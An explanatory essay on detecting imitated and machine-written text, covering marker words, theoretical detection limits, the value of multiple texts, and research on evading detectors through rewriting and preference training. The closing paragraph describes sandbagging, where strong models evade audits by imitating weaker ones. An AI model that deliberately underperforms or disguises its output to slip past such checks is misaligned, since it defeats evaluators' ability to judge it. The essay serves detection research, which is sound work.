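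The guests could look at combinations of markers instead. Suppose half of Tom's emails are short with 5 exclamation marks, and half are long with 1. Mira copies his mix of lengths and his mix of exclamation marks, but doesn't notice that the two go together. Half of her fakes are short and half have 5 exclamation marks, as in Tom's real emails. But a quarter are long with 5 exclamation marks and another quarter are short with 1, and Tom never writes either kind. A guest who knows this will catch half the fakes without suspecting any real emails.

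If Mira fixes that too, the guests will need a habit she doesn't know about.

### What happened to "delve"

Academic writing provides a rough natural experiment, because researchers published lists of words that language models overuse, and authors could read them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv. Two papers had drawn attention to words such as "intricate" and "realm" in March and April 2024, and these words and "delve" began to decline in April. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had identified in a less noticed paper, kept rising.

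Some researchers conclude that writers began to avoid the notorious words while still using the models. Others attributed the decline in these words to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but the decline had started a month earlier. The timing is a good argument that GPT-4o didn't start the decline, though newer models could still explain much of what followed.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old rate in 2026. Cokyasar also found marker words declining in engineering abstracts during 2025.

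Less conspicuous habits changed as well. Using only function words, a program distinguished 2021–2023 conference papers from 2024–2026 ones with an AUROC of 0.86. The same comparison around 2014 gave only 0.58. The newer papers use "across" and "beyond" more and "of" and "is" less, changes that hardly anyone would think to hide. But the program identifies when a paper appeared, not whether a model helped write it, and Kosch and colleagues found that the style had started to change before authors could have used such models.

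Even a famous marker doesn't always disappear. The em dash is perhaps the best-known sign of machine writing, yet dashes used as punctuation rose from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000 words in the conference's 2026 papers, the highest rate in its history. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes were about 1.9 times as common in 2025 as before in press releases from members of the US Congress. It also notes that some people naturally use em dashes and some users of language models remove them, so the marker can't show who wrote a particular release.

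### How well could any test do?

If an imitation is good enough, no test can work well on a single text, however secret its markers. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends on the total variation distance, or TV. This is the largest gap that any yes-or-no rule can achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of genuine texts it flags. In the example of short and long emails, the best rule flags half of Mira's fakes and none of Tom's emails, so TV is 0.5. The limit is

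$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

By the definition of TV, a rule that flags a share *x* of genuine texts can flag at most a share *x* + TV of the fakes, or all of them if *x* + TV exceeds 1. AUROC is the average share of fakes caught as the false-alarm rate *x* goes from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit over *x* gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes a test can catch with 1% false alarms |
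|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a teacher or a court. To catch 90% of fakes while accusing only 1% of honest writers, an examiner needs a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of text must overlap very little.

The limit applies to any two sources of text, such as one person's emails and a model trained to mimic that person, but it doesn't determine how close an imitator can get. Sadasivan and colleagues expect better models to close the gap, and they estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, were closer to human text than smaller ones. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups appeared. This discards most of what stylometry relies on, so the true distances could be much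 larger than their estimates.

### Why more texts help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to applying it to one text at a time, because an examiner who suspects a social media account can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose Mira's fakes now average about half an exclamation mark more than Tom's emails, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and vary just as much. A guest who judges single emails can hardly tell them apart. But averages vary less than single emails do. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent emails is smaller by a factor of √*n*, so with 100 emails the same difference amounts to 2 standard deviations. If the counts follow bell curves,

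$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Emails averaged | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.998 |

If Mira halves her error, the guests need four times as many emails. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV².

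The emails in this example are independent, but real ones often aren't. If they all come from one month, Tom may have been cheerful throughout. If this creates a correlation of just 0.1 between any two of his emails, and Mira's fakes are equally correlated, the AUROC for 100 emails falls from 0.92 to 0.67. More emails from that month would barely improve it, but emails from other months would. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that examiners need more texts when the texts depend on one another.

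Averaging also assumes that all the texts have the same origin. Suppose a student writes 19 essays and has a model write one more, which differs from the student's usual style by 2 standard deviations on some marker. Testing that essay alone gives an AUROC of 0.92, but averaging the marker over all 20 essays lowers it to about 0.62.

A second text can help a lot. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, averaging two independent scores should have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else about the pairs probably helped.

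### Fooling one detector and not another

How well real evasion works depends on which detector the examiner uses. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) had models write Reddit comments and then tried several ways of disguising them. Two of their detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, rely on how predictable a text is. A third, StyleDetect, compares a text's style embedding with those of 100 undisguised machine texts. The first three rows of the table come from one experiment and the last three from another, which used a different set of models.

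| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Model optimised against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Model optimised against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini told to copy an author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| TinyStyler, a style-transfer program | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Optimising a model against Fast-DetectGPT helped its text evade that detector and Binoculars, but hardly affected StyleDetect, because the model's own style was still detectable. StyleDetect had the advantage of 100 examples, but that doesn't explain the whole result, since a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style scored only 0.64 to 0.67 in this experiment.

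The AUROC of 0.35 is also a sign of overshoot. It is below 0.5, so Fast-DetectGPT usually rated the machine comment as more human than the human one, and the model had gone past human writing on the detector's scale. An examiner who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.65, the same as before the optimisation. Sadasivan and colleagues found a larger reversal with DetectGPT, the method that Fast-DetectGPT builds on. When they had a program rewrite machine text, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.25, which reversing the scores would turn into 0.75. But an examiner rarely knows whether anyone has disguised a text, and reversing the scores on undisguised text would make the detector worse than guessing.

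TinyStyler had the opposite effect, making the comments somewhat harder to identify by style but much easier to identify by predictability. The disguise would therefore have made them easier to identify for an examiner who used both kinds of detector.

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that style is hard to hide because there is no general human style to aim for. A model that only tries not to sound like a machine doesn't end up sounding like any particular person. To test this, they built a stronger rewriter that imitates individual people and tries to avoid detection. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors they tried.

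Detection recovered with more texts. In a test on blog posts by newer models, the best detector scored 0.59 on one rewritten post, 0.87 on five, 0.98 on ten and a perfect 1 on 25, counting only results with at most 1% false alarms. Ten of these short posts contain no more words than a student essay. On Reddit, the rewriter remained hard to detect with up to 50 comments. It was trained only on Reddit, and Rivera Soto and colleagues think the more formal style of the blogs made its blog posts easier to detect.

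Rivera Soto and colleagues measured overall similarity to the target's style, not whether the rewriter exaggerated particular habits. Some of the rewriter's output looks like caricature. It gave one polite blender review three exclamation marks in a row, a "soo" and a misspelling of "consistency", but the person it was imitating may really write like that.

### Training a model to sound human

Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* that a model can fool detectors without writing much more like a human. They pushed two small models towards human style with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one kind of output over another. They scored detectors by F1, which accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, averaged over human and machine texts.

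On news articles by Llama 3.1, one round of training cut the score of the detector Binoculars from 0.99 to 0.33, which a detector would get by calling every article human. RADAR, whose developers had prepared it for rewritten text, fell less, from 0.94 to 0.79 with one version of the training and to 0.58 with another. The results also depended on the model. A detector trained on ordinary articles by Gemma 2, the other model, still scored 0.99 after Gemma's training.

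Pedrotti and colleagues then measured how well a long list of markers, including grammar and vocabulary, together separated Llama's articles from human ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the result was 0.76 both before training and after the ordinary version of the training, and 0.71 after a version aimed at ten chosen markers. So an examiner could still use many differences, but the existing detectors weren't using them.

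Some markers got worse. In the version aimed at ten markers, Llama's distance from human writing fell from 0.41 to 0.05 for variety of vocabulary within 100-word passages, but rose from 0.10 to 0.45 for the share of words that carry content, which was also among the ten. These distances have no sign, so we can't tell whether the training moved Llama past the human value or in the wrong direction.

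Training that helps a model evade detectors can make its text easier for people to identify. Raters saw a human article and a machine article and had to pick out the machine's. By majority vote, they were right on 52% of the pairs with Llama's ordinary articles and 70% after the training. For Gemma, their accuracy fell from 79% to 65%.

### Who has the advantage?

Secret markers are valuable because the imitator has to get all of them right. Suppose Mira is off by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 100 independent markers. Adding up these errors improves detection as much as averaging 100 emails would, so the guests could reach an AUROC of 0.92 on a single email. Real markers are strongly correlated, so a list of 100 would give a lower AUROC.

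This also requires knowing the direction of each error, such as whether Mira uses too many commas or too few. Otherwise the guests can only add up how unusual an email is on each marker, in either direction, and the AUROC drops to about 0.58. A known baseline helps because someone who has read Mira's ordinary emails can predict which of her habits will show up in the imitation and whether she will probably use each marker more or less than Tom does.

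With language models, an approximate baseline may be enough, because different models evidently share much of their style. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave StyleDetect examples from one model and tested it on text by another. It scored between 0.75 and 0.91 on their stricter measure, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 when the examples came from the model that wrote the text.

The imitator also has to learn the target's habits. If Mira has read only 16 of Tom's emails, her estimate of his average on any marker will typically be off by about a quarter of a standard deviation (1/√16), even if she reads them perfectly. Guests who have hundreds of his emails know his habits better than she does, and can notice when she copies something that was common only in the few emails she saw.

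But the test is difficult to keep secret. Once researchers publish a list of suspicious words, writers can delete them, and anyone can run a draft through a public detector before sending it. An expert who testifies about a disputed text may have to explain the method, which would help later imitators.

Good imitation has drawbacks, though they are often small. The stronger rewriter took 5.6 seconds per text on one processor, about ten times as long as a model that Rivera Soto and colleagues had optimised against a detector. A million comments would therefore take 65 days instead of 6, but the difference would hardly matter to someone who needs a single essay. The rewrites also strayed further from the original meaning than ordinary paraphrases, scoring 0.85 for similarity compared with 0.93.

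A long deception is harder to sustain. Jamie Starbuck had to write as his wife for almost three years, and every email gave the linguists more evidence. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that many examiners already have several texts from the same person, since teachers keep old essays and websites keep users' posts. Taken together, these texts can show whether an account or a student's work looks machine-written. But if a student has used the same model for every essay, a teacher who compares the latest one with the rest will find that they match.

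### Why a normal result proves little

A text that doesn't exaggerate may still be an imitation. Suppose 30% of imitations noticeably overuse an author's favourite phrase, while 5% of the author's own texts do. A text without this excess then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, for imitation over authenticity. If half the disputed texts were imitations, about 42% of those without the excess would still be imitations.

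That calculation assumes imitators don't know about the check. Those who do can keep the phrase within the author's usual range. If they go beyond it only as often as the author does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing the check is no evidence that the author wrote the text. The check might still be worth keeping because it could catch careless imitators.

A very typical text can even be evidence of imitation if imitators take care not to exaggerate. Judging by Mira's second batch, an email from her is three times as likely as one from Tom to have exactly 3 exclamation marks. In the earlier semicolon example, a typical rate was mild evidence of authenticity only because those imitators tended to exaggerate.

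Passing a test is evidence of authenticity only to the extent that informed imitators fail it. An examiner could measure this by telling volunteers or models exactly what the test checks, asking them to beat it, and counting how many succeed. An examiner who tries the test only on imitators who don't know about it will overestimate how strong the evidence from a pass is.

The same reasoning applies to a low test score, since a strong model can pass both the person-fit and below-chance checks by failing the questions a weaker model would fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners published in December 2025, found that inspecting outputs did not expose models that closely imitated weaker ones.
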